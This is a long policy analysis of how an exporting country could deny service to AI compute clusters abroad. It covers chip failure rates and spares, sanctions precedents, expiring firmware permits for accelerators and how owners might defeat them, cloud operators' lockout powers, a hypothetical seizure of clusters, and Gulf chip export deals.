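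*N* = 35,000 × 0.91<sup>*t*</sup>

The cut-off cluster would have about 31,900 accelerators after one year and 26,400, or three-quarters of the original number, after three. It would take more than seven years to lose half.

Counting interruptions can overstate permanent failures, however, because restarting the machine clears some faults and one bad server can interrupt a job many times. In Meta's later job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers. But the count misses chips that fail while idle, and chips may fail more often as they get older. For the first few years, 9 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

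The later job also allows a newer estimate. Faults in GPU memory and computing circuits caused 30 percent of its interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, which implies that about 3 percent of GPUs fail each year if each server holds eight. They also say that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If GPUs caused the same share of those failures, about 9 percent would fail each year. Salpekar and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures, so a rate anywhere from 3 to 9 percent fits Meta's recent experience.

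Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on the older A100, though a GPU can correct or survive many such errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on a large American research system and found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. Meta, by contrast, found that memory was the leading cause of interruptions in its later job. Failure rates evidently vary a lot with the machines, the work they do and the method of counting.

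### Spares and salvage

Operators already keep spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an openly documented language model, was trained on 60 servers with four more in reserve, and hardware problems occurred almost every week. The same ratio would give A about 2,300 spare accelerators. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* estimates that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. At 20 percent, A would need 7,000 spares.

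The table shows how many accelerators A would have in use after three years without deliveries, if spares do not fail in storage. The 15 percent rate allows for faster wear or poor maintenance.

| Permanent failures per year | No spares | 2,300 spares | 7,000 spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31,900 | 34,200 | 35,000 |
| 9% | 26,400 | 28,300 | 32,600 |
| 15% | 21,500 | 23,200 | 26,800 |

With 7,000 spares and a 9 percent failure rate, A would run at full size for more than two years. The spares would be expensive, because A would have to buy a fifth more accelerators, and the extra ones would earn nothing in storage. A host country that expected trouble might still think them worth the money, and an exporter that wanted to prevent stockpiling would have to limit the original sale.

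These figures also depend on technicians being able to move working accelerators from one server to another. If each server holds eight and a single failure takes the whole server out of use, only about 10 percent of the servers would still be complete after three years at a 9 percent annual failure rate. A would then have around 3,600 usable accelerators instead of 26,400. In practice, technicians can swap modules, and some jobs can run on a server with fewer than eight. But a site without repair skills would still lose usable accelerators much faster than the accelerators themselves fail.

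Other parts break less often and have more suppliers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites Alibaba figures in which 0.057 percent of the links between servers and network switches failed each month, or about 0.7 percent a year. Many companies in several countries make cables, power supplies and cooling pumps, so an American refusal to sell them would mainly be a nuisance.

Refusing parts is therefore a poor way to stop a project that will finish within a year, since A would still have at least nine-tenths of its accelerators. It does more over five years, but by then newer chips will probably have made the cluster much less valuable anyway.

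### Western aircraft in Russia

The sanctions on Russian aviation are the largest recent test of denying parts and support for machines already in use. In late February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union and the United States banned exports of aircraft and aircraft parts to the country. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support in the first days of March. Russian airlines were then flying about 500 aircraft leased from foreign companies. Most of those planes stayed in Russia, where a new law let the airlines register them locally.

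The airlines kept flying by taking parts from grounded aircraft and buying others through third countries. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. Passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to about 95 million in 2022, partly because Russia closed several southern airports and other countries closed their airspace. Passenger numbers recovered to about 112 million in 2024.

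Engines were harder to maintain. In October 2024 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that Russian airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets because of engine problems. Those engines need specialised overhauls that Russian workshops could not provide.

An AI cluster should cope better than an airline with being cut off from its suppliers. An aircraft cannot fly safely with a worn-out engine, and aviation rules require many parts to be replaced after a fixed period even if they still work. A cluster can lose hundreds of accelerators and keep running, and nobody is in danger if one fails in use. Operators of both can salvage parts from units they no longer use. Obsolescence is a bigger problem for the cluster, because it becomes outdated sooner than an airliner, which can earn money for 25 years.

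### Service engineers in Chinese chip factories

Withdrawing service had much quicker effects in China's chip industry. On 7 October 2022 the United States announced new rules, including restrictions on Americans supporting advanced chip production in China. Those restrictions took effect on 12 October. Within days, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research had halted support at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, and the Dutch company ASML had told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Lam Research expected the new rules to reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

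The withdrawal did immediate damage because suppliers' engineers worked inside the factories. They installed new tools, replaced worn parts and kept existing tools within very fine tolerances. Even a fully equipped factory can produce too many faulty chips if nobody adjusts the tools properly.

YMTC nevertheless survived, raising about $7 billion from state-backed investors and buying more equipment from Chinese suppliers. In early 2025 it was selling a new generation of memory chips. The effect of losing service is hard to separate from the effect of losing new American tools, because Washington also put YMTC on a trade blacklist in December 2022. Together the measures delayed the company's expansion but did not close its existing factory.

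Installation A needs much less hands-on help than a chip factory, because accelerators do not need constant recalibration and local engineers already run the site. Installation B is closer to the Chinese case, because an American company's staff do the skilled daily work and the owner would have to learn it after they left.

### Nvidia's departure from Russia

Nvidia's own withdrawal from Russia is a more direct comparison, though outsiders know less about its effects. The company suspended sales there in March 2022 and announced in October that it would close its Russian office and end all activity in the country. Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, and Yandex, an internet company, had already built supercomputers with Nvidia GPUs. Both launched AI chatbots in spring 2023 and have since released newer models. Losing the manufacturer's local support evidently did not end large-scale AI work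 in Russia, but neither company has published how many of its older GPUs have failed.

Replacements also reached Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there between April and August of that year, worth about $300 million. The servers were designed to hold AI chips from Nvidia or AMD. Each can hold eight accelerators, so if full they would contain nearly 8,900, enough to cover A's losses for almost three years at a failure rate of 9 percent.

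## Permission to run that expires unless renewed

A cluster that loses its updates and spare parts keeps working until something breaks. With time-limited authorisation, each chip would instead stop when its permit ran out, so a government could shut it down just by refusing to renew the permit.

An owner can defeat a shutdown command much more easily than a permit that expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding security hardware to AI chips, points out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can therefore block a stop signal. It describes refusing renewal as the only reliable form of remote off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that nobody can count on reaching a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. If the chip needs a permit, an owner who blocks all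 messages also blocks the renewal, and the chip stops running when the permit expires.

Nvidia's current accelerators need no permit, but researchers have proposed adding one through new firmware and building stronger versions into future hardware.

### The 2024 firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal design that needs only a firmware update. The design, called offline licensing, lets a chip check a permit without a network connection. The permit is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

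Petrie's sample permit allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last

10<sup>15</sup> / (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 590,000 seconds

or just under a week. The chip handles permits as follows:

1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, as recent Nvidia chips already do.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for an unused permit.
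3. It checks that the permit names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
4. If it finds no valid permit, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
5. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that nobody can use the permit twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another permit.

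A chip could store several permits and move from one to the next without interrupting a job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* allows for reduced capacity, rather than a complete stop, when a permit expires. A scheme from the research institute RAND would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its performance. At that level, installation A's 35,000 accelerators would do the work of 350.

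An owner might try to avoid the permit check by reinstalling older firmware, which has a genuine signature but doesn't require a permit. To prevent this, a counter in protected memory records the oldest version the chip will accept, and the counter can only increase. Once the owner has installed the new firmware and raised the counter, the chip rejects earlier versions. The regulator can ask for attestation to confirm that the counter has increased.

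A similar counter could record used permits, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for it. If each permit used one bit, five years of weekly permits would need about 260 bits, and five years of 90-day permits about 20. Switching a chip off would use up permits faster, because in the basic design the chip loses the rest of its current permit. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a permit signed for that number. Old permits would then be useless, but the site would need a new permit after every restart.

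The operator of an air-gapped site would collect the chips' identity numbers, send them to the regulator from a computer elsewhere, by email if necessary, and carry the signed permits back in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows for manual renewals where a digital connection is unavailable. Disconnecting a site ends telemetry and location checks, but the chips would still need permits.

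### What a refusal would do to installation A

Suppose that all of A's accelerators had arrived with permit firmware, that each permit covered 90 days of continuous running, and that the renewal dates were spread evenly over the fleet. If the regulator refused every renewal from today, the number of chips still running after *t* days would be

*N* = 35,000 × (1 − *t* / 90)

| Days after the refusal | Chips stopped | Chips running |
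|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,700 | 32,300 |
| 30 | 11,700 | 23,300 |
| 60 | 23,300 | 11,700 |
| 90 | 35,000 | 0 |

If renewals stopped, about a third of the chips would stop working within 30 days and all of them within 90. Hardware faults would take more than four years to disable a third of the fleet, assuming a failure rate of 9 percent a year and no spares.

The host would still get some use from the cluster, since the average chip would run for another 45 days. A training job that needed 30 more days of the whole cluster could finish in about 38 days if the engineers kept redistributing the work among the remaining chips. An exporter that wanted to stop a job would therefore have to refuse renewals well before the job was due to finish.

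Spare permits would delay the effect further. If every chip had one in reserve, none would stop for the first 90 days and the last would stop after 180. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more permits only after attestation that a chip has used its old ones. Without a stockpile, the first chips would stop almost immediately, so *g* would be close to zero. The substitution time, *s*, would be very long, because no other supplier could issue a valid permit. The operator would have to replace the accelerators or find a way around the check.

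Shorter permits would make a refusal take effect sooner but require more administration. A would need about 142,000 permits a year if each lasted 90 days, and 1.8 million if each lasted a week. With weekly permits and no reserve, a week-long failure at the regulator's office would also stop all of a compliant customer's chips.

The regulator could also attach conditions to renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tying renewal to reports of a chip's activity or location. A chip that failed a location check could then lose its permit, whereas today it would keep running.

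### What could go wrong

These calculations assume that the firmware controls the chips as intended. This requires each chip to verify the firmware's signature, reject older versions and keep records in memory that the owner cannot easily alter. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 can do all this, although it doesn't specify how much protected memory is free. The regulator and the manufacturer must also keep their private keys secret, because someone who stole the regulator's key could issue permits, and the manufacturer's key could be used to sign firmware that doesn't require them. Petrie recommends unannounced inspections, where possible, to look for tampering and missing chips.

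The firmware design gives limited protection against an owner who can take the hardware apart. Someone with the right equipment might interfere with the meter, the memory or the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

A software flaw could be more damaging, because the same exploit might work on every chip running that version. The manufacturer could fix the flaw in a new release, but an owner who benefited from it would have an incentive not to install the fix. Nvidia had a similar problem in 2021, when it limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency and, within weeks, accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Petrie thinks permits would probably be simpler to engineer than the mining limit, which had to recognise a particular kind of work, but a mistaken release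 could undo them in the same way.

The amount of protection needed depends on who owns the chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose periodic authorisation through firmware and compare it to remotely deactivating a stolen iPhone. They want it to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and do not expect perfect security. A smuggler with a few hundred chips may not be able to afford a specialised laboratory to break the protection, but a government with 35,000 probably can.

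Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that even a state would struggle to modify thousands of chips one by one. Against states, Ansari recommends protection that leaves evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, as in nuclear verification. This suits a treaty whose members still admit inspectors. It is much less useful after a host country has broken with the exporter and closed the site, because evidence of tampering doesn't switch off the chips.

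### Chips already sold and future chips

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a demonstration in three months and a more robust version in six, and that deployment might begin within a year. Ansari was more cautious in an April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms. The table gives the review's ratings for the mechanisms closest to service denial.

| Mechanism | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| Cloud company refuses a customer | Currently deployable |
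| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into hardware | Requires research and development |
| Permits enforced by hardware | Requires research and development |
| Remote disablement | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

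"Requires research and development" means that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The two assessments differ partly because Petrie wanted a minimal system that would make evasion unreliable or expensive, while Ansari considered whether a mechanism could withstand an owner with physical access. Ansari also chose the more conservative rating when sources disagreed. Petrie's timetable is believable for a first version that deters ordinary smugglers, but it doesn't help much in estimating when a government could rely on permits against another government.

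For chips already sold, the main obstacle is that the owner has to install the update. A will keep starting on its present firmware indefinitely, and the new version would add a restriction that the owner could not reverse. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible, or otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. An American law might not bind A's owner, and those conditions would work only on an owner that wants more chips or continued support.

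New units of an existing chip model are easier to control with expiring permits if the manufacturer cooperates, because it can load the permit firmware and raise the version counter before the chips leave the factory.

Two further proposals would redesign the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes placing thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which blocks some essential logic unless it has recently received authorisation. According to Ansari, each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for protection against tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* instead proposes putting a supervising processor in a sealed enclosure. This would be easier to protect, but a successful attack on that one processor could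 defeat the whole system.

Nobody had manufactured either design when Ansari wrote. The review cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread use another four years. If work had started in 2026, chips with built-in permits would have become common between about 2031 and 2034, and accelerators sold in the meantime would lack this hardware.

### China's summons over the H20

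Buyers may object to a remote switch even if they only suspect it exists. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip adapted for the Chinese market. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator told the company to explain alleged security risks and supply supporting documents. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had disclosed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* notes that the regulator did not name these experts.

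Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The next month, the same regulator ordered large technology companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026, Beijing restricted imports of the more powerful H200 to special circumstances such as university research.

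China probably had reasons besides suspicion of a hidden switch for restricting purchases of Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* describes the September order as part of an effort to rely less on American technology. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists support for domestic chipmakers, security concerns and bargaining with Washington as possible motives for the H200 limits.

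Chinese companies evidently worried less than their government. They had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion. The Standard's *Nvidia says no longer shipping 'Hopper' AI chips to China* reports that Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper family in its third quarter, before it stopped shipping them. The H20 case is therefore good evidence that a rumoured switch can give a rival government grounds to restrict purchases, but weaker evidence that commercial customers would refuse chips with a disclosed permit, or that a friendly host country would react as China did.

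### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Within days, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered the accusations in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that the company's GPUs contained any such mechanism and arguing that they never should. He argued that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would destroy trust in American technology. His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and users trusted it less because officials could get access.

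The warning about hackers applies more to a shutdown command than to a permit. An attacker who stole the regulator's key could issue permits to smugglers but could not switch off anyone's chips, because the design has no off command. To stop chips from running, the attacker would have to interrupt renewals. With 90-day permits, a week's interruption would stop about 8 percent of the chips, or none if each had a spare permit.

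The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because permits make every chip depend on one authority by design. If that authority collapsed or acted unfairly, customers would lose the use of machines they had paid for. Nvidia notes that its GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A government could require permits only for data-centre accelerators, but hospitals and airports may depend on data centres too.

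The most direct reply to Nvidia is *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy organisation. It defends the location checks that the proposed act would require, but does not defend permits. It argues that location software would not be a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden access and the software would be openly documented and under the owner's control. It also argues that the United States could sell chips to more countries if it could verify where the chips were.

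Only part of this defence applies to permits. A government could publish a permit system's design and invite outsiders to test it, and a buyer could agree to the terms before paying. But the CAIS Action Fund also points out that location software cannot stop a chip and that the bill does not require a kill switch. A permit system is meant to stop a chip when its permit lapses, and the buyer cannot withdraw consent afterwards.

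Nvidia distinguishes between hardware switches and optional software that the user controls. That distinction is less clear now that Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence at some foreign cloud companies. The tool will support Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

Market access may be the best argument for permits. Petrie suggests they could let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Customers who can already buy ordinary accelerators gain nothing by accepting permits, but those who would otherwise get no accelerators might accept them. The customers most willing to accept permits could therefore be those the US government trusts least, and some of them would have the strongest reasons to try to defeat the check.

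### Who should hold the key

Petrie advises against letting the chipmaker decide on renewals, because it has commercial interests and might, for example, want to avoid bad publicity from a refusal. The chipmaker could still distribute permits that a regulator had approved. Making the US government the sole regulator would give it the most direct control, but Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving one state that much power over them.

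A permit can instead require signatures from several parties, which Petrie suggests as a protection against stolen keys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a national regulator or a treaty body, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a way to make a standoff between rival powers more stable. If a permit needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, the chips stop only when at least *n* − *k* + 1 parties refuse to sign.

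| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Keys a thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker's | The chipmaker, or a government that can give it orders | 1 |
| The US government's | The US government | 1 |
| All of three governments' | Any one of the three | 3 |
| Any two of three governments' | Any two acting together | 2 |

If all three governments had to sign, Washington could still stop the chips alone, but so could each of the others. If any two signatures were enough, Washington could stop the chips only if another government also refused to sign. That would reassure a host country that feared sudden or unfair treatment, but would make the permits a less dependable tool for the exporter. If the host were one of the three, it could keep its chips running with one other government's signature.

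Joint control also raises practical problems. Ansari found no prototype, and lists open questions including who should sign and what to do if a signatory doesn't respond. If every signature were required, the chips would stop whether a government refused to sign or only missed the deadline.

The chipmaker could still undo any of these arrangements. The chip can verify the governments' signatures only because its firmware contains their public keys, and only the chipmaker can sign that firmware. If Nvidia released a signed version without the permit check, deliberately or by mistake, any owner who obtained a copy could install it, and the governments could no longer stop the chip by refusing to sign permits.

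## Cloud management and colocation: who can switch the service off

Cloud companies already have a cruder form of control than an expiring permit. An American company that manages a data centre abroad holds the administrator credentials, so it can use ordinary software to lock everyone else out within minutes. But the chips stay in the building, and the people there can eventually make them work again.

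### Five roles at one site

Different parties can hold five roles in a data centre: the owner of the land and building, the owner of the chips, the operator, the holder of the encryption keys, and the customer. The key holder decides who can read the stored data, which is scrambled to anyone without the key. The customer pays to run programs on the chips and may deal only with the operator. The three imaginary installations divide these roles as follows.

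| Role | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of land and building | Host country's company | Host country's company | Local landlord |
| Owner of the chips | The same company | The same company | US company |
| Operator | The same company | US cloud company | The same US company |
| Holder of the keys | The same company | US cloud company, by default | The same US company, by default |
| Customers | Local and foreign companies | Mostly local companies and ministries | The US company's cloud customers in many countries |

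The American company holds the encryption keys by default, but large cloud companies also let customers keep keys on their own equipment. A ministry that does this at B can stop the operator from reading its stored files, but the operator can still switch off the machines that process them.

### What an operator can do in minutes

As long as the connection works, the operator's staff can take four measures from an office in another country.

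| Measure | When it takes effect | What the site needs to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke accounts | At once for new logins, later for users who hold a valid token | A new identity service |
| Stop machines | Within minutes | Control of each server's management functions |
| Withhold keys | When a machine restarts or opens locked data | The keys, or an unlocked copy of the data |
| Erase data | Within minutes, if the operator destroys the keys | A backup |

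The operator can reverse the first three measures if the dispute ends, but deleting the last copy of an encryption key makes the data permanently unreadable. Cloud companies therefore guard against hasty deletion. Amazon's key service makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a key, although they can disable one immediately.

None of these measures damages the chips, and an operator abroad cannot remove the chips or stop the host from wiping the disks and installing new software. The operator can slow that work by changing the password on each server's management controller, a small separate computer that engineers use to restart or reinstall the server remotely. Technicians would then have to reset the passwords by hand. B has 4,375 servers with eight accelerators each, so at half an hour per server the resets would take about 2,200 hours of work, or seven days for 40 technicians.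 A hostile operator could also overwrite the firmware of servers and network switches, which would take longer to repair, but at B this would damage another company's property.

A host that cuts the cables first can prevent all four measures. An operator could guard against this by setting its machines to shut down after, say, an hour without contact. But an accidental cable break would then stop its customers' work too, a serious drawback for a safeguard that may never be needed. The setting also disappears when somebody reinstalls the server, unlike a permit check in the chip's firmware.

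### Two services that Microsoft withdrew

Cloud companies do cut off customers for political reasons, as two disputes involving Microsoft in 2025 showed. On 18 July the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49 percent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's email and Teams messaging. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had acted without notice, had blocked it from its own data despite fully paid licences, and was applying European sanctions that neither Indian nor American law required it to follow. Microsoft said little publicly except that it was discussing continuity of service with Nayara. On 30 July the court heard that Microsoft had restored the services.

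The refinery kept running, and within days Nayara had moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. The case also shows that governments other than the exporting one can cause a withdrawal, since Microsoft is American but the sanctions were European.

The other dispute concerned the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process in which Khan lost access.

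The two accounts can both be true, because one official can lose a mailbox while the institution keeps its service. Neither establishes who disconnected Khan. The court evidently took the risk seriously, since in October it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package of open-source programs.

Nayara and the court both found new email quickly because many companies sell it and it needs no special equipment. The management of 35,000 accelerators is much harder to replace. However, a host country could take over the accelerators, whereas the email service ran on Microsoft's own machines.

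### Seizing B and C

Suppose relations between the host country and the United States collapse, and police enter both B and C at nine in the morning. Nobody has seized an AI cluster of this size, so the timings here are estimates, and they assume the host has competent engineers.

In the first hour the police escort the American staff out and cut the outside cables. If the American company learns of the raid before the cables are cut, from an alarm or a phone call, it can stop the machines and disable the keys. It may hesitate to erase anything at B, because most of the data belongs to local customers. It has better reasons to erase everything at C, where it owns the machines and the data may include an American developer's models.

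If the police are quicker, jobs already on the machines continue for a while. This is the host's best chance to steal data, because a running machine holds its keys, and often a complete AI model, in memory. Specialists might be able to copy them unless the machine uses confidential computing. A leading model could be worth more to the host than the chips. Restarting a machine ruins the chance, because its memory empties and it then needs keys from a service it can no longer reach.

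By the next morning most jobs have finished or crashed. The host has 35,000 accelerators at each site, with electricity and cooling, and almost no computing. Its engineers then have to replace:

- the identity service and the control plane;
- the operating system, driver and libraries on every server;
- the settings of the internal network, which lets thousands of accelerators work on one job;
- the storage system, and any data without a backup;
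- the monitoring tools that find faulty parts.

Free software covers most of this list. Slurm, a program that assigns jobs on many research supercomputers, is open source, although Nvidia now owns the company that develops it. The engineers can copy Nvidia's driver and CUDA from any site that has them. They could probably have single servers answering requests with a trained model within weeks. Large training jobs would take longer to get working, because one badly configured switch or slow server can hold up thousands of accelerators.

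Skilled staff may be harder to find than software. Most people who have run clusters of this size work for companies like the one whose facility the host has just seized. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workforce studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. An Emirati takeover would therefore depend on foreign engineers willing to stay, perhaps at the risk of American sanctions.

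Recovery should be quicker at B than at C. B's owner bought the machines, so it has the purchase records and probably the network plans, and its engineers may have worked beside the American staff. C's landlord knows the building but is unfamiliar with the machines. Large cloud companies also design parts of their own servers. Amazon's Nitro cards, for example, handle a server's networking, storage and security, and Amazon writes their software. If C had similar servers, the host might have to buy thousands of replacement servers and move the accelerators into them.

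The table gives one plausible recovery at each site.

| Weeks after the raid | Share of B's accelerators in use | Share of C's accelerators in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–12 | 50% | 0% |
| 13–26 | 90% | 50% |
| 27–52 | 90% | 80% |

On these figures, the host loses the equivalent of 12 weeks of full computing at B and 24 weeks at C, so in the first year it gets 77 percent of a year's computing from B and 53 percent from C. After that, both sites age the same way as A. The American operator can thus deny the host several months of computing, which might be decisive if a training job is urgent, but not the remaining years of the chips' useful life.

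B's owner could shorten the gap by preparing in secret, for example by training a second team and testing a local control plane on spare servers, but C's landlord has no machines to practise on. The host would also have to weigh the computing power gained against the loss of future chips.

### How much foreign computing has an American operator

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* provides the best available count, covering 775 data centre projects outside the United States. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, first by asking an AI search tool the same question about each country, and found projects in 123. They checked every entry by hand and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. The projects include existing and planned supercomputers and clouds, with a total investment of about $360 billion. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers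 used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country's company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects but much of the money, because they tend to run the big ones. Leaving out investment with no known operator, their share is about 75 percent. The researchers combine the 48 percent with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States:

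0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this calculation, the US government could claim jurisdiction over roughly 76 percent of the world's computing capacity, based on either where it is located or who operates it.

That number is uncertain. China publishes little about its data centres, so the total probably omits many Chinese-run machines, which would make the American share too high. Some planned projects had not named an operator and may have chosen an American one later, which would make the share too low. Investment also buys land and buildings, and their cost varies by country.

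The definition of "operator" matters even more for service denial. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services, and their starting list of American operators included Equinix, which mainly rents out space in data centres. A company that rents out space can cut the power to a tenant's servers, but it doesn't usually hold the tenant's credentials. The 48 percent therefore measures how much foreign capacity is at sites or on clouds run by an American company. The share that an American company could lock remotely may be smaller.

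Hardware dependence was broader still. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs, including those with no American operator.

### Who runs the Gulf's chips

That study's data predate the Gulf's largest AI deals, which give American operators a large share of the chips. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati group, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services" in the region. Under those terms, most of the chips would have been in roughly C's position, and G42's 100,000 a year would have been closer to A's.

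The approvals that followed were much smaller. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, announced plans in November 2025 to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain and the same number for G42. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but published no detailed list of them. According to Just Security, only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

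Washington has since disclosed slightly more about the conditions in a later deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the agreement covers physical access, remote access and "know your customer" checks, which require a company to identify its users. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The deal allows up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for American-operated data centres. The announcement doesn't specify who may hold administrator credentials at the Qatari company's sites, which would matter most in a dispute, though the conditions on remote access could settle this.

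The United States gave the UAE much freer access to advanced chips in July 2026, partly as a reward for fighting alongside it against Iran. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive the chips without a licence. So can G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. None of these approvals requires an American company to run the machines, so the Emirati defence ministry could build its own version of A.

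Just Security concluded that Washington had given up control over computing power and that firms like G42 could now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. That is a fair description of G42's position for now, but other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence unless the Commerce Department approves them. General restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply to everyone, and a separate rule in November 2026 put limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

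The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The expiry would affect only new purchases, so G42's engineers could keep running the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that the condition baffled export-control experts, since it might mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority stake. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported that Emirati officials had signalled a plan for majority American ownership. Any of these changes would give Washington more legal power over G42. They would have less effect on who could physically stop the machines if the same engineers in Abu Dhabi still held the credentials and answered to the same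 managers. That would change more if an American parent company moved the control plane out of the UAE.

American ownership would also hurt G42 commercially, because the company sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep their computing out of foreign control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

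Saudi Arabia has less secure access to chips than the UAE. June Park of Singapore Management University told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia's Humain relies on a licence that the United States can revoke, whereas the UAE's status is written into the export regulations.

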